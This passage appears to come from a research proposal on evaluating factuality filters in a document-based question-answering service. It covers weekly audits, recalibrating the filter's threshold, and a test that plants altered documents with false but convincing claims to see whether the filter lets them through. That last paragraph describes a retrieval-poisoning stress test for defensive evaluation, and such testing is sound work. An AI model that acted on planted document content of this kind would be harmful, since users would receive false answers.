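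A field trial could run for several months in a service that already answers questions from documents, and include at least one change of model. Each week, specialists would repeat the audit from the previous section. With 200 non-empty outputs a week and a true factuality rate of 90%, chance would move the measured rate by about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would usually be obvious within a week. The trial should report the non-empty rate, the factuality of non-empty answers and the share of answers sufficient for the user's question weekly, because an average over the whole period could hide a drop after a change.

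The comparison should include the old threshold, unchanged, and a threshold recalibrated after each change on, say, 300 newly labelled answers. Recalibration is the simplest remedy, and none of the three studies compares CoFact or ExAUL with recalibration using the same number of labels. If recalibration restores factuality within days, reweighting and user feedback would be worth adding mainly where labels are scarce or questions change faster than specialists can check them.

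To test the filter on false claims that look true, the developer could insert altered documents into a copy of the service that no user sees. Some of the planted claims should be chosen because the filter scores them highly. A scorer that kept most answers factual and non-empty under these conditions would resolve Chen and colleagues' main objection. If every available scorer either let the planted claims through or left the answers empty, recalibration would not help, and the developer would have to check the documents before the model reads them.
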